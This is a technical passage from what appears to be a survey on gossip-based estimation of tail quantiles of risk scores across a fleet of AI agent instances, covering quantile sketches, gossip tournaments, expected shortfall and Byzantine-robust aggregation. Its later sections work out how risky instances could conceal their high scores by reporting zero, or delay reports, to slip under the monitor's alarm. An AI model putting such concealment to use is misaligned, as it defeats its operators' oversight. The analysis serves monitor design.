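Database researchers had a similar problem with streams of data too long to store. They solved it with the quantile sketch, a small summary of many values from which a program can compute approximate quantiles. A sketch is mergeable if combining the sketches of two data sets gives one that is as accurate as a single sketch of all the data. Masson, Rim and Lee (2019), in *DDSketch*, call this property crucial for large distributed systems, where each machine has only some of the data. But according to Pulimeno, Epicoco and Cafaro (2025), in *Distributed P2P quantile tracking with relative value error*, the popular t-digest is mergeable only in a restricted sense that rules out most distributed uses.

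Many sketches that limit the rank error are built from compactors. A compactor is a buffer that, when full, sorts its values, keeps every second one and doubles its weight. A buffer holding 1, 4, 6 and 9, each with a weight of 1, might become 4 and 9, each with a weight of 2. The number of values at or below 5 stays at two, but the number at or below 7 falls from three to two. One compaction can shift a rank by at most the old weight. ReqSketch, part of the open-source library Apache DataSketches, uses compactors to give a relative rank guarantee, with less error towards the tail. Domes and Veselý (2025), in *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors*, give a refined version with a much simpler proof that merging preserves this guarantee.

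Merging sketches by gossip is harder than merging them along a tree of machines. If A merges with B and both later merge with C, C receives the same scores twice. Haeupler and colleagues analyse a method that tolerates these repeats. Each node starts with one random score and, in every round, adds the whole collection of a random peer to its own, so collections double in size. They prove that the repeats do little harm if ε is large enough, and that compaction can shorten the messages. But a compacted collection still needs on the order of

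(1/ε)(log log n + log 1/ε)

scores. With ε = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is about 14,000 if the constant is 1, which is more than the fleet has.

### DDSketch: buckets that grow with the score

DDSketch avoids the problem of repeats because it consists only of counts, which nodes can average in the same way as any other numbers. It divides the positive numbers into buckets whose width grows in proportion to the values in them. The user chooses a relative error α, which determines the ratio between one bucket boundary and the next:

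γ = (1 + α) / (1 − α).

Bucket i counts the values x with γ^(i−1) < x ≤ γ^i, so the index of the bucket for x is

i = ⌈log_γ(x)⌉.

When a query lands in bucket i, the answer is 2γ^i/(γ + 1), which equals (1 − α)γ^i. This is too low by exactly a fraction α if the true value is at the top of the bucket, γ^i, and too high by nearly the same fraction if the true value is just above the bottom. Anywhere else in the bucket, the error is smaller.

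With α = 0.01, γ is about 1.0202. A score of 0.5 falls into bucket −34, which runs from 0.4966 to 0.5066, and the estimate for that bucket is 0.5015. A score of 0.01 falls into bucket −230, which runs from 0.00985 to 0.01005. About 461 buckets cover every score from 0.0001 to 1. Zero has no logarithm, so scores of 0 need their own counter, which may hold the largest count in a well-behaved fleet.

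The number of buckets can grow too large when nobody knows the range of the data in advance, so DDSketch merges its two lowest buckets whenever it exceeds a limit of m buckets. This loses accuracy at the low quantiles to preserve it at the high ones, a sensible choice for someone monitoring the upper tail. Epicoco, Melle and colleagues (2020), in *UDDSketch*, object that the accuracy proof for a limited number of buckets applies only to distributions whose tails fall off quickly enough. With other data, the merged region can grow until it includes the quantile the user wants.

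UDDSketch instead merges all neighbouring buckets in pairs, so bucket i becomes bucket ⌈i/2⌉ and γ becomes γ². The relative error rises from α to

α′ = 2α / (1 + α²),

which for small α is almost exactly double. The loss is the same at every quantile, and a limit on it follows from the range of the data. With 1,024 buckets and scores between 0.0001 and 1, the relative error is at most about 0.9%. With 128 buckets it is at most about 7.2%. A fleet monitor knows the range of its scores beforehand, so it could fix the buckets once and never merge any.

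### Value error and rank error

A relative value error of α means the returned score differs from the true quantile by at most a fraction α of that quantile. The advantage of a value error over a rank error is clearest in heavy-tailed data. For the 99th percentile of the Microsoft network delays described earlier, a value error of 1% would allow only answers from 1,855 to 1,893 microseconds, whereas a rank error of 0.02 allowed answers up to 74,265. Masson and colleagues report that the monitoring company Datadog uses DDSketch widely, and Apache Druid's *DDSketches for Approximate Quantiles module* recommends it for the upper quantiles of network latencies.

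Value error, unlike rank error, only makes sense for data with a natural zero. Pulimeno and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to every value changes what the guarantee means. For an instance with 1% of its actions flagged, a 1% error in the risk score is 0.0001. If the operator stored the unflagged share instead, 0.99, a 1% error would be 0.0099, and the flagged share could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.0199. The bucket counts should therefore describe the flagged share.

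Value error cannot smooth out a jump in the fleet's own values either. One more bad instance can still lift the exact 99th percentile from 0.01 to 0.5, so an operator who compares a percentile with a threshold needs accurate counts near the jump.

### DUDDSketch

DUDDSketch, which Pulimeno and colleagues published in July 2025, averages UDDSketch counts by gossip. Each node builds a sketch of its own data. It then repeatedly contacts a neighbour, and both replace the count in each bucket with the average of their two counts. If their buckets differ in width, the node with the finer buckets first merges them until the two sketches match. The nodes also average the number of data points they started with and estimate the number of nodes, n, much as in push-sum. To answer a query, a node multiplies its average counts by its estimate of n and adds them up from the lowest bucket until it reaches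 the required rank.

This is the pairwise averaging of Jelasity and colleagues, applied to many numbers at once, so its convergence follows from theirs. Let D be the total of the squared deviations of one count from its average at the start, and C = 1/(2√e), or about 0.303, the share of the variance that remains after each round. With probability at least 1 − δ, every node's count after r rounds is within

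√(D · C^r / δ)

of the average. This assumes that nodes pick their partners at random from the whole network, and that no node fails.

In the fleet of 10,000 with 100 instances above 0.2, D is 99 for the count of scores above 0.2. Getting the error below half an instance, with δ = 0.01, takes 25 rounds, compared with 900 for repeated counting, and gives the nodes every quantile instead of one. But with 461 eight-byte counts in each message, 25 rounds could send nearly 2 gigabytes across the fleet, compared with 80 kilobytes for a central collector. An operator who only cares about scores above 0.1 could use a single counter for everything below, reducing the number of counts to about 116.

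The experiments simulated between 1,000 and 15,000 nodes, each with 100,000 data points and a sketch with α = 0.001 and at most 1,024 buckets. Nodes could contact only their neighbours in a random graph. In one type of graph each new node added five links, and in the other nodes had about ten neighbours on average. Pulimeno and colleagues compared the answers for 11 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, with those of a single UDDSketch that had processed all the data. The errors they report therefore measure only the error added by gossip, not the sketch's own error.

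With uniform, exponential and normal data, this difference was almost zero after 10 rounds and vanished by round 15. A harder data set took about 25 rounds. Its nodes were in groups of at most 100, each with its own range of values, so nodes in different groups shared no buckets. Pulimeno and colleagues call this input adversarial because of how they arranged the data, though every node was honest. This data set is the closest match to a fleet monitor, where each instance contributes one score and only a hundred of the scores are in the tail.

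The simulations included three kinds of churn. In the harshest, nodes failed with a probability of 0.01 and never came back. In the other two, nodes left and rejoined after random intervals, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution in one case and partly from an exponential one in the other.

| Data | No churn | Nodes leave and return | Nodes fail for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, exponential or normal | almost exact after 10 rounds | little affected | little affected |
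| Separate range for each group | almost exact after about 25 rounds | converges, but more slowly | error no longer tends to zero |

Pulimeno and colleagues suggest that permanent failures may have split the network into parts that could not communicate. Lost counts are another likely cause, because if only a few nodes hold the values in some range, their failure removes part of that range. A test with 10,000 nodes and real household electricity measurements also converged in a few rounds, with or without churn. In all these tests, a node could detect that its partner had failed during an exchange and restore its own earlier counts, which is not always possible in real networks.

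The published query procedure would need one change for a fleet. It rounds each bucket's count up to a whole number before adding it to the running total, so each non-empty bucket can add almost one too many. This error is negligible with the billion data points in the 10,000-node simulations, but with 10,000 scores in 300 non-empty buckets, it could shift the answer by up to 300 ranks, three times the size of the tail. Adding the counts first and rounding once would fix this.

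### Tournaments

The algorithm of Haeupler and colleagues needs no histogram. Each message contains a single score. Each node replaces its current score with one it has seen and keeps its original score separately for the next run.

For a high quantile, each node begins by asking two random peers for their current scores and adopting the larger. Suppose a share ℓ of nodes hold a score below some value. A node ends the step with such a score only if both of its peers held one, so

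ℓ(i+1) = ℓ(i)².

High scores therefore spread. For the 99th percentile, the share of nodes holding one of the top 1% of scores after t steps is

1 − 0.99^(2^t).

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share holding a top-1% score | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 27.5% | 47.4% | 72.4% |

After six steps the original 99th percentile is close to the median of the scores that nodes now hold. A full seventh step would go too far. Haeupler and colleagues deal with this by having each node take the larger of two scores in the last step only with a certain probability, and otherwise copy the score of one random peer. In this example a probability of about 0.10 in the seventh step brings the share to 50%. For a low quantile, nodes take the smaller of two scores instead. (The introduction to the paper has these two cases the wrong way round, but the algorithm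 itself is correct.)

These steps also increase the share of nodes that hold a score near the target. At the start, the scores within ten ranks of the target, from rank 9,890 to 9,910, make up 0.2% of the fleet's scores. After the seventh step, nearly 7% of nodes hold one of these scores, about 46.5% hold a lower score, and about 46.5% hold a higher one.

The nodes now need to agree on the median. In each further step, a node asks three random peers and adopts the middle score. It ends up with a score below the target range only if at least two of the three peers held one. If a share p of nodes hold such scores, the share after the next step is

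p(i+1) = 3p(i)² − 2p(i)³,

and the same formula applies to scores above the range. Starting from 46.7%, the share falls to 45.1%, 42.6%, 39.0%, 33.8%, 26.5%, 17.3%, 8.0%, 1.8% and 0.1%, and after the tenth step it is below one node in 10,000. Finally, each node takes the median of a few more random scores, in case it is one of the last to hold a wrong one.

Seven steps with two requests each and ten steps with three take 44 rounds in total. The answers total about 3.5 megabytes. Once the nodes have the 99th percentile, each can compare it with its own original score, so an honest instance can detect that it is in the tail and raise an alarm itself.

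### How accurate the tournaments are in a fleet of 10,000

The calculation so far treated the shares as exact, but they vary because nodes choose their peers at random. After the first step, 199 nodes on average hold one of the top 100 scores. The actual number typically differs by about 14, which has the same effect as moving the target by seven ranks. Later steps add smaller errors because more nodes hold a tail score by then. Adding the variances of all the steps gives a typical error of about ten ranks in the final answer.

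For the alarm at 0.2, the result is therefore reliable if fewer than about 80 or more than about 120 instances are above the threshold, and uncertain in between. That is a little worse than a guaranteed ε of 0.001, but still useful.

This estimate is not a proof, and the theorem for the tournaments does not cover a fleet of this size because it requires ε to be at least a constant times n^(−0.096). If the constant is 1, the smallest permitted ε for 10,000 nodes is 0.41, which would allow almost any answer for the 99th percentile. An ε of 0.001 would require about 10³¹ nodes. The condition comes from how the proof adds up random errors, so the tournaments may work far better than this condition implies, but an operator would have to show that by simulation.

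For smaller errors, Haeupler and colleagues use the tournaments in an exact algorithm. The nodes find one approximate quantile just below the target and another just above it, discard all the scores outside this range, and copy the remaining scores to the nodes that have lost theirs. After 25 repetitions, enough nodes hold copies of the answer for a last tournament to find it. The algorithm takes O(log n) rounds, at most a constant multiple of the time needed to spread one message. In a fleet of 10,000, however, spreading the two limits and counting a rank exactly takes about 63 rounds per repetition. That adds up to more than 1,500 rounds, so the older method of repeated counting would probably be faster. Haeupler and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, and a practical version could use fewer repetitions.

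### Bounds on the number of rounds, and random failures

The approximate algorithm takes

O(log log n + log 1/ε)

rounds. The second term is the time needed to magnify the target range. It starts with a share of 2ε of the scores and grows by roughly a constant factor in each step until it is a substantial part of the network. The first term comes from the end of the process, when the share of wrong scores is small and the formula for the middle of three is close to 3p². The share is then roughly squared in each step, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of log n. Going from 10,000 nodes to 100 million adds a single step here.

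No gossip algorithm can do much better. Haeupler and colleagues consider a network whose nodes hold the values from 1 to n, and another in which every value is higher by 2εn. The right answers for the two networks differ by more than the permitted error, but the networks share most of their values, and only about 4εn nodes start with a value that shows which network they are in. The number of nodes that have seen such a value grows at most fourfold in each round, except with a tiny probability. So any algorithm with fewer than log₄(8/ε) rounds, or fewer than ½ log log n, fails with a probability of at least one third, even with messages of unlimited size. For ε = 0.02 this means at least five rounds are needed. At n = 10,000 the result applies only to values of ε above roughly 0.01.

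The tournaments also tolerate random failures. In each round, a node may fail to carry out its operation, with a probability that can vary by node and round but never exceeds a constant μ below 1. To compensate, each node contacts more peers than it needs and uses the first two or three good answers. For μ = 0.1, the proof has each node make eight requests per step instead of two. A node that gets too few good answers drops out, but at least a third of the nodes remain to the end. The others then ask random peers for the result, and after t more rounds all but n/2^t of the n nodes have it, so 14 extra rounds are enough for 10,000 nodes.

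A lost message is less serious here than in push-sum, where part of the total is lost too. Copying a score leaves the original in place, so a node whose request fails can try another peer.

The failures in this theorem are milder than crashes, though. A failing node can't make its own request, but its peers can still read the score it holds. Like push-sum, the tournaments miss the scores of instances that crash before the first round.

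### Expected shortfall

A quantile and one more average are enough to compute expected shortfall. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR*, use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev developed. For a fleet it becomes

ES(φ) = the minimum over t of { t + A(t) / (1 − φ) },

where A(t) is the fleet average of max(x(i) − t, 0), the amount by which each score exceeds t. The minimum occurs at t = Q(φ). (Wang and colleagues use the formula for a different purpose. Their agents look for a common decision that minimises the average of each agent's own tail risk, and this average can be low even if a few agents are very risky.)

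The nodes first find the 99th percentile by any of the methods above. Each node then starts push-sum with the amount by which its score exceeds that value, or with 0 if it doesn't. With 9,900 instances at 0.01 and 100 at 0.5, the percentile is 0.01 and the average excess is 0.0049. Dividing by the tail fraction, 0.01, gives 0.49, and adding the percentile gives the correct answer, 0.5.

Because the formula is a minimum, a wrong quantile can only make the result too high, and usually not by much. If t is j ranks away from the correct quantile Q(φ), the excess is at most j/(n − k) times the distance between them, where n − k is the number of instances in the tail. In a tail of 100 instances, a quantile that is off by ten ranks and by 0.05 in value raises the expected shortfall by at most 0.005.

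Dividing by 0.01 multiplies any error in the average by a hundred, so to get the expected shortfall to within 0.01, the nodes have to average the excess to within 0.0001. This takes about 31 rounds. With DUDDSketch they can skip this run, because they can already estimate the tail scores from the bucket counts.

### Comparing the methods

DUDDSketch looks like the best choice for a fleet of honest nodes with enough bandwidth. It gives all the quantiles at once, and it has worked in simulations where each node was connected to only a few neighbours. The tournaments send far less data but require each node to be able to sample the whole fleet at random. The later algorithms that withstand false messages build on the tournaments.

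The table gives the round counts for the 99th percentile of 10,000 scores, all calculated from the formulas above. The DUDDSketch count also agrees with the simulations on the harder data.

| Method | Growth in rounds | Rounds for 10,000 nodes | Message | Error | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated counting, random candidates | O(log² n) | about 900 | a few numbers | none, if every count is exact | random peers from the whole fleet |
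| DUDDSketch | O(log n) | about 25 | up to 1,024 counts | relative value error α, once the counts settle | connected; the bound assumes random peers |
| Approximate tournaments | O(log log n + log 1/ε) | about 44 | one score | rank error, typically about 10 ranks | random peers from the whole fleet |
| Exact algorithm built on tournaments | O(log n) | more than 1,500 | a score and a weight | none, with high probability | random peers from the whole fleet |
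| Expected shortfall, after finding the quantile | O(log n + log 1/error) | about 31 more | two numbers | value error of 0.01, plus a small excess if the quantile is wrong | as for push-sum |

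## What false reports can do to a tail estimate: limits known by 2018

The methods described so far all rely on honest reports. Here, a liar is any instance that sends false values, on purpose or not. A better protocol can prevent some of the damage liars do. The rest would remain even if an honest collector received every report.

### One liar in push-sum

If one ordinary instance in the push-sum count of instances above 0.2 starts with 500 instead of 0, the sums add up to 600 instead of 100. The weights still add up to 10,000, so every node's estimate converges to 0.06 instead of 0.01.

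Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues point out this weakness in *Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations*. Mass conservation preserves the 500 invented units along with the honest ones. The nodes still agree with one another, so the result doesn't look wrong. Restarting the computation in every epoch doesn't help, because the liar can repeat the false report.

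Simple checks on messages don't help much either. Honest sums are mixtures after the first round, so a receiver can't require each sum to be 0 or 1. It could reject any message whose ratio of sum to weight is above 1, but a liar that invents 500 units of both still raises the result to 600/10,500, or 5.7%. If receivers also refuse weights above 2, the liar can send 2 units of each to 250 peers in the same round. It can hide the tail just as easily by inventing 90,000 units of weight and no sum, which brings the result down to 0.1%.

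If a central collector accepted only a 0 or a 1 from each instance, the same liar could move the count only from 100 to 101, so the other 499 units of error are due to the gossip protocol.

### Which statistics survive a false input

*Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) examines attacks that remain possible even when the protocol works correctly. In its model, each sensor has a secure link to a trusted base station, which computes a statistic from the readings. An attacker controls a few sensors and chooses what they report. In Wagner's example, a building turns on the air conditioning when the average room temperature passes a threshold, so someone can cool the whole building by holding a cigarette lighter under one sensor.

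One liar can shift an average of n readings by any amount δ by adding δn to its own reading. No protocol can prevent this, because the weakness is in the average itself. A count is much safer, since k liars can change it by at most k, provided the base station checks that each report is a 0 or a 1. Limiting each reading to a range from l to u also helps, because k liars can then move the average by at most k(u − l)/n.

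Wagner compares statistics by their breakdown point, the smallest share of false values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For a weighted sum of the sorted readings, the breakdown point depends on how close the nonzero weights come to either end of the list. The median uses only the middle, so its breakdown point is one half. The 99th percentile of 10,000 readings is the one at rank 9,900, with 100 above it, so its breakdown point is 1%. Expected shortfall gives weight to the highest reading, so its breakdown point is 0.

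The table applies this to the example fleet, in which 9,900 instances score 0.01 and 100 score 0.5.

| Statistic | True value | Ten ordinary instances report 1 | Ten bad instances report 0 | Breakdown point without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0149 | 0.0159 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Exceedance fraction above 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.009 | none, as it stays between 0 and 1 |
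| 99th percentile | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Expected shortfall at 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.451 | 0 |

The 99th percentile changes the most in this fleet, even though its breakdown point isn't zero. It falls exactly at the jump between the fleet's two scores, so one false high report is enough to move it from the lower score to the higher one. Wagner warns that the breakdown point is informative only for unbounded estimates. Risk scores can't exceed 1, and an estimate can be badly wrong while still well below 1.

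Wagner recommends estimating a typical value with the median or a trimmed average, which leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of readings. The advice is sound, but his appendix greatly understates how far false readings can shift the trimmed average. It places the 95th percentile of normally distributed readings 1.645σ/√n above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of readings. The correct distance is 1.645σ, regardless of n. With that correction, 100 false readings among 10,000 can shift the trimmed average by up to about 0.037σ, more than three times its ordinary error. Under Wagner's formula, the error grows by only 6%.

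### How far liars can move a quantile

Suppose k = βn instances lie, and the collector returns the report at rank r = φn. At least r + k instances have a true score of s(r + k) or less. At most k of them lie, so at least r reports are still no higher than s(r + k), and the returned value can't be higher either. The same argument from the other end gives a lower limit. The returned value therefore lies between

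s((φ − β)n) and s((φ + β)n).

False reports can push the estimate to either limit. If the k lowest-scoring instances all report 1, the other scores each move down k places in the sorted list, and the collector returns s(r + k).

No other rule can guarantee a smaller rank error. When up to ten of 10,000 instances may lie, the report at rank 9,900 could have a true rank of 9,890, if ten instances that reported lower scores belong above it, or 9,910, if ten that reported higher scores belong below it. The collector sees the same reports in both cases, so choosing a different report would only make the error larger in one of them. Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues likewise conclude that no rule can guarantee a rank error ε smaller than β.

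Gossip adds its own error to the error from false reports. If the computation is accurate to ten ranks and ten instances send false reports, the answer may be 20 ranks off. An alarm that should sound when more than 100 instances are above 0.2 is then unreliable if the true number is anywhere from 81 to 120.

The upper limit exists only while φ + β is at most 1. When the collector estimates the 99th percentile, 100 agents sending false reports can make it return the highest true score in the fleet, and 101 can make it return any value they choose. An estimate of the median stays bounded with almost 5,000 such agents.

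### Inflation and concealment

How much damage false reports do depends on whether the liars want to cause a false alarm or to hide. A saboteur who wants a false alarm does best by having ordinary instances report 1. Instances that want to hide will report 0, and those in the tail have the most to hide.

If the worst 1% of the fleet report 0, the reported 99th percentile is the true 98th. The list now begins with 100 zeros, so the report at rank 9,900 is the true score at rank 9,800. How much this matters depends on how fast the scores rise towards the top. Suppose the share of instances that score above x is

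(0.01/x)²

for x between 0.01 and 1. This is a Pareto tail with exponent 2, a common model for data with a few very large values. The quantile at level φ is then 0.01/√(1 − φ), which gives 0.1 for the 99th percentile and 0.071 for the 98th. The report is 29% too low. With an exponent of 1, which means a heavier tail, it would be 50% too low, and with an exponent of 3 it would be 21% too low.

| Number of liars | Reported 99th percentile if ordinary instances report 1 | Reported 99th percentile if the worst instances report 0 |
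|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.082 |
| 100 | about 1, the highest true score | 0.071 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.058 |

Inflation distorts the estimate more than concealment does because scores are further apart near the top. Concealment has a smaller effect here only because this distribution is smooth. In a fleet where 150 instances score 0.5 and the rest score 0.01, the 99th percentile is 0.5. If 50 of the 150 report 0, it falls to 0.01.

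The breakdown point understates how easily liars can conceal a tail. Forcing the 99th percentile down to 0 would take 9,900 liars among the 10,000 instances, but hiding a tail of 100 instances takes only false reports from those 100. Concealment is also harder to investigate than a false alarm. An operator can read the logs of instances that claim high scores, but an instance that hides its high score looks like thousands of ordinary ones.

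If c of the n instances report scores above the threshold and at most k lie, the true exceedance fraction is between (c − k)/n and (c + k)/n. The arithmetic is similar for silent instances, except that the operator can count missing reports but has to assume a value for k.

### Expected shortfall with a cap

Without a cap on the scores, a single liar can make the expected shortfall as large as it wants. If every score lies between 0 and M, one false report can change the sum of the highest (1 − φ)n scores by at most M. With βn liars, the expected shortfall therefore changes by at most

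βM / (1 − φ).

For φ = 0.99, each liar has a hundred times as much influence on the expected shortfall as on the fleet average. Suppose all 10,000 instances score 0.01 and ten of them falsely report 1. The average rises by 0.001, and the 99th percentile stays at 0.01. The expected shortfall rises from 0.01 to 0.109, close to the largest change the formula allows.

Lowering the cap reduces the liars' influence and the information in the measure at the same rate. With a cap of 0.2, those ten liars could raise the expected shortfall by at most 0.02, but a fleet with a hundred instances at 0.9 would look the same as one with a hundred at 0.2.

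These limits assume that every node runs the computation honestly. The two-step method described earlier averages the excess by push-sum, so it shares push-sum's weakness. A node that invents 50 units of excess raises the expected shortfall by 0.5.

### Byzantine agreement and the one-third limit

Without a collector, a liar can also send different scores to different peers. Even if every node gathers all 10,000 reports and sorts them, two honest nodes may then compute different percentiles. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when honest nodes can avoid this. It is enough to solve the problem for one sender at a time, subject to two conditions:

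- All honest receivers use the same value.
- If the sender is honest, they use the value it sent.

Three nodes can't meet these conditions if one of them may lie. Suppose A sends its score to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B received 0 from A, but C claims to have received 1. A may be honest and C lying, in which case B must use 0, or A may have sent two different values. B can't distinguish the two cases, so it must always use the value it received directly from A, and so must C, for the same reason. When A has sent two values, B uses 0 and C uses 1, and they disagree.

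Three nodes cannot reach agreement if one of them is a liar. If a method worked for 3m nodes with m liars, three nodes could each simulate a third of the group and use it to solve this impossible case. Agreement therefore requires at least 3m + 1 nodes, so a fleet of 10,000 can tolerate at most 3,333 liars.

With four nodes and one liar, two rounds of messages are enough. A sends its score to B, C and D. They pass on what they received to each other, and each takes the median of its three values. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each hold the true score twice and one false value, so their median is right. If A is the liar and sends three different scores, the other nodes all hold the same three values and choose the same median.

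The proof assumes that messages between honest nodes arrive unaltered, and that a receiver knows who sent each message and can detect a missing one. An attacker who can create fake identities breaks the assumption about senders. If nodes can also sign messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the one-third limit no longer applies. Two contradictory scores signed by the same node prove that it lied, so even three nodes can cope with one liar.

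The same limit applies to approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues also consider receivers who only have to act within ten minutes of one another and, if the sender is honest, within ten minutes of the time it gave. This still requires more than two thirds of the nodes to be honest, because a method that worked with fewer could also solve the exact problem, by sending "attack" as one o'clock and "retreat" as two o'clock.

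The method for unsigned messages requires far too many messages to be practical at this scale. It is recursive, with one more level of message exchange for each false-reporting node it has to tolerate. For one sender and 10,000 nodes, 100 of which send false reports, the number of messages has more than 400 digits.

The one-third limit seldom matters for a tail monitor. With 101 liars, the 99th percentile of the reports can be meaningless, even though the fleet can still agree on the reports with 3,333. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their methods only ensure that every processor uses the same value. If the hundred risky instances all report 0 to everyone, the fleet will agree on a hundred zeros. Lamport and colleagues suggest having several devices measure anything important. For an agent's risk score, that would mean a second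 observer with its own access to what the agent did.

### Agreement on a median or a chosen rank

When honest nodes start with different values, ordinary Byzantine agreement doesn't require the agreed value to be representative of them. Stolz and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity*, also required it to be close to the median of the honest nodes' values. Their algorithm tolerates up to t liars among at least 3t + 1 nodes, takes t + 1 phases, and produces a value at most t places from the honest median.

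*Byzantine Agreement with Interval Validity* (Melnyk and Wattenhofer, 2018) extended this to any rank. In its auction example, there are ten bids, up to t = 3 of them false, and the bidders want the fourth lowest honest bid. That bid is fourth in the full list if all three false bids are high, and seventh if all three are low. Choosing a bid midway between these positions therefore gives an error of at most about t/2 places. Each node makes this choice from the bids it has received. The nodes then exchange their choices, discard those that are too low or too high, and agree on one within the honest range.

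The limit of t/2 ranks is better than the limit of βn ranks derived above only because the target is different. Melnyk and Wattenhofer look for a rank among the honest nodes' values, whereas a fleet operator wants a rank among the true scores of all instances, including the liars. If all hundred bad instances lie, the honest nodes' 99th percentile is 0.01, and a protocol that returns 0.01 fully meets its guarantee. Their target suits an operator who thinks the liars are outsiders causing trouble, but not one who fears that the risky instances are hiding their scores.

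The protocol still takes t + 1 rounds and a number of messages proportional to n³. For 10,000 nodes, that is around a trillion messages if the constant is 1, compared with 270,000 for the push-sum count. *SENATE* (2018), a protocol for wireless networks, reduces communication by having a small group of "senators" agree on a median-valid value, which the other nodes then adopt. This works when a few nodes can represent the rest. A group of 100 would contain on average only one instance from the worst 1%, so the members' own scores would provide little information about the tail.

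All these results assume that messages arrive within a known time. If delays have no limit, a node can't tell a slow honest peer from a liar that will never answer, so it has to decide without waiting for everyone. *A Fair and Resilient Decentralized Clock Network for Transaction Ordering* (2023) proves that in this case, with f liars, no protocol can guarantee a value closer than f places to the honest median. When messages arrive on time, the paper's protocol gets within about f/2 places.

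*DORA* (2023) has a case that shows how much a shift of a few places in rank can change a median. In a version with the fleet's numbers, 200 honest nodes hold 0.01, one honest node holds 0.5, and 100 liars report 1. The median of all 301 reports is 0.01. A node that stops waiting after 201 reports may have received 100 reports of 0.01, the single 0.5 and all 100 lies, which gives a median of 0.5.

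Errors in a tail estimate are largest when delays and lies shift the estimate in the same direction. Suppose the 50 worst of 10,000 instances answer too late to be counted and the next 50 falsely report 0. The 99th percentile of the 9,950 reports received is then the true score at rank 9,801, a shift of 99 ranks. This is almost twice the shift that 50 liars can cause on their own.

### Approximate agreement and filtering

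Approximate agreement requires honest nodes to finish with values that are close together, though not necessarily identical, and within the range of the honest inputs (Fuchs, Ghinea and Parsaeian, 2025, *Round-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees*). Dolev and colleagues studied the problem in 1986, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) traces a widely used family of filtering rules to that work. In the basic version, each node collects its peers' values, discards the t highest and the t lowest, averages the rest and repeats.

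Requiring outputs to lie within the honest range is a weak guarantee for a tail monitor, because in the example fleet any answer between 0.01 and 0.5 qualifies. The filter also tends to produce answers near the low end of that range. Suppose t is 1 and six honest nodes have scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5. Each node discards one 0.01 and the 0.5, which is the only score worth an alarm, and they all arrive at 0.015 in a single round.

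On a sparse network, a node can filter only its neighbours' values. LeBlanc and colleagues worked out in 2013 how much connectivity this filtering requires, using definitions that Lee and colleagues restate. The liars are F-local if every other node has at most F liars as neighbours. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least r neighbours outside that group.

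Robustness is defined this way because filtering removes links. If every node ignores up to k of its neighbours, an r-robust network is still at least (r − k)-robust. A node that discards up to F values above its own and up to F below it ignores at most 2F neighbours. A (2F + 1)-robust network therefore remains 1-robust, which is enough for information from at least one node to reach all the others.

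Having many neighbours doesn't guarantee robustness. Suppose a fleet has two customer environments with 5,000 instances each. Each instance is connected to every other instance in its own environment and to one partner in the other. It has 5,000 neighbours, but only one is outside its environment, so the network is only 1-robust. Suppose also that every instance in one environment scores 0.01, every instance in the other scores 0.5, and F is 1. Each instance receives only one value that differs from its own and discards it as a possible lie, so the two environments never agree even though no instance has lied.

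### Robust rules discard what the monitor has to measure

The filter behaves as its designers intended in these examples, because its purpose is to give the typical score despite some corrupted data. Van Elst, Colin and Clémençon (2025) define the α-trimmed mean in *Robust Distributed Estimation* as the average of the observations left after removing a share α from each end. With α = 0.01, the trimmed mean of the example fleet is 0.01, and it would still be 0.01 if the hundred bad instances scored 0.9 instead of 0.5.

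Filtering by neighbours discards even more. Suppose 1% of the fleet may lie and each node has 30 random neighbours. A node then has 0.3 lying neighbours on average, but to be 99% sure that no node has more than F lying neighbours, the operator has to set F to 5. Each node then discards up to ten of its 30 values. An ordinary node has 0.3 neighbours from the worst 1% on average and almost never more than five, so the filter removes practically every honest high score in the first round. The risky instances' own values soon fall too, because each averages its score with about 25 low ones.

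A filter that sees only the reports can't tell false reports of failure from true ones. If 100 instances honestly report 0.5 in one fleet, and 100 instances falsely report 0.5 in a healthy fleet, the reports are the same, so any rule must give both fleets the same answer. More generally, a rule that prevents k false reports from moving an estimate by more than δ also prevents k instances that really fail and report it from moving the estimate by more than δ.

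This determines how small a problem a monitor is guaranteed to detect. Suppose up to k instances may lie and the operator wants no false alarms when no instance is above the threshold. The alarm must then stay silent when k instances report high scores. If k risky instances may also hide by reporting low scores, the alarm is certain to sound only when more than 2k instances are above the threshold. With ten possible liars, the smallest group sure to be detected is 21. With a hundred, it is 201, or 2% of the fleet.

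An operator who accepts some false alarms can do better. Wagner, who warns against using robust statistics to find a needle in a haystack, gives the example of a fire alarm that has to sound as soon as any one sensor detects smoke. The alarm can't wait for a second sensor to confirm the report, so the operator has to accept that anyone with a match can set it off. This design also doesn't help if the sensor nearest the fire falsely reports no smoke.

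## Gossip algorithms built to withstand false reports, 2022 to 2026

Ten instances that send false reports can shift a percentile by ten ranks even if a reliable collector receives every report. In ordinary gossip they can cause far more error, because other nodes pass on the false values. Several algorithms published since 2022 are designed to prevent this extra error. Only one set of them computes a percentile while some nodes deviate from the protocol. Its proven guarantees are too weak for a tail of 1%, but a direct calculation suggests that it performs much better than proven.

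### Limiting how far one message can move a node

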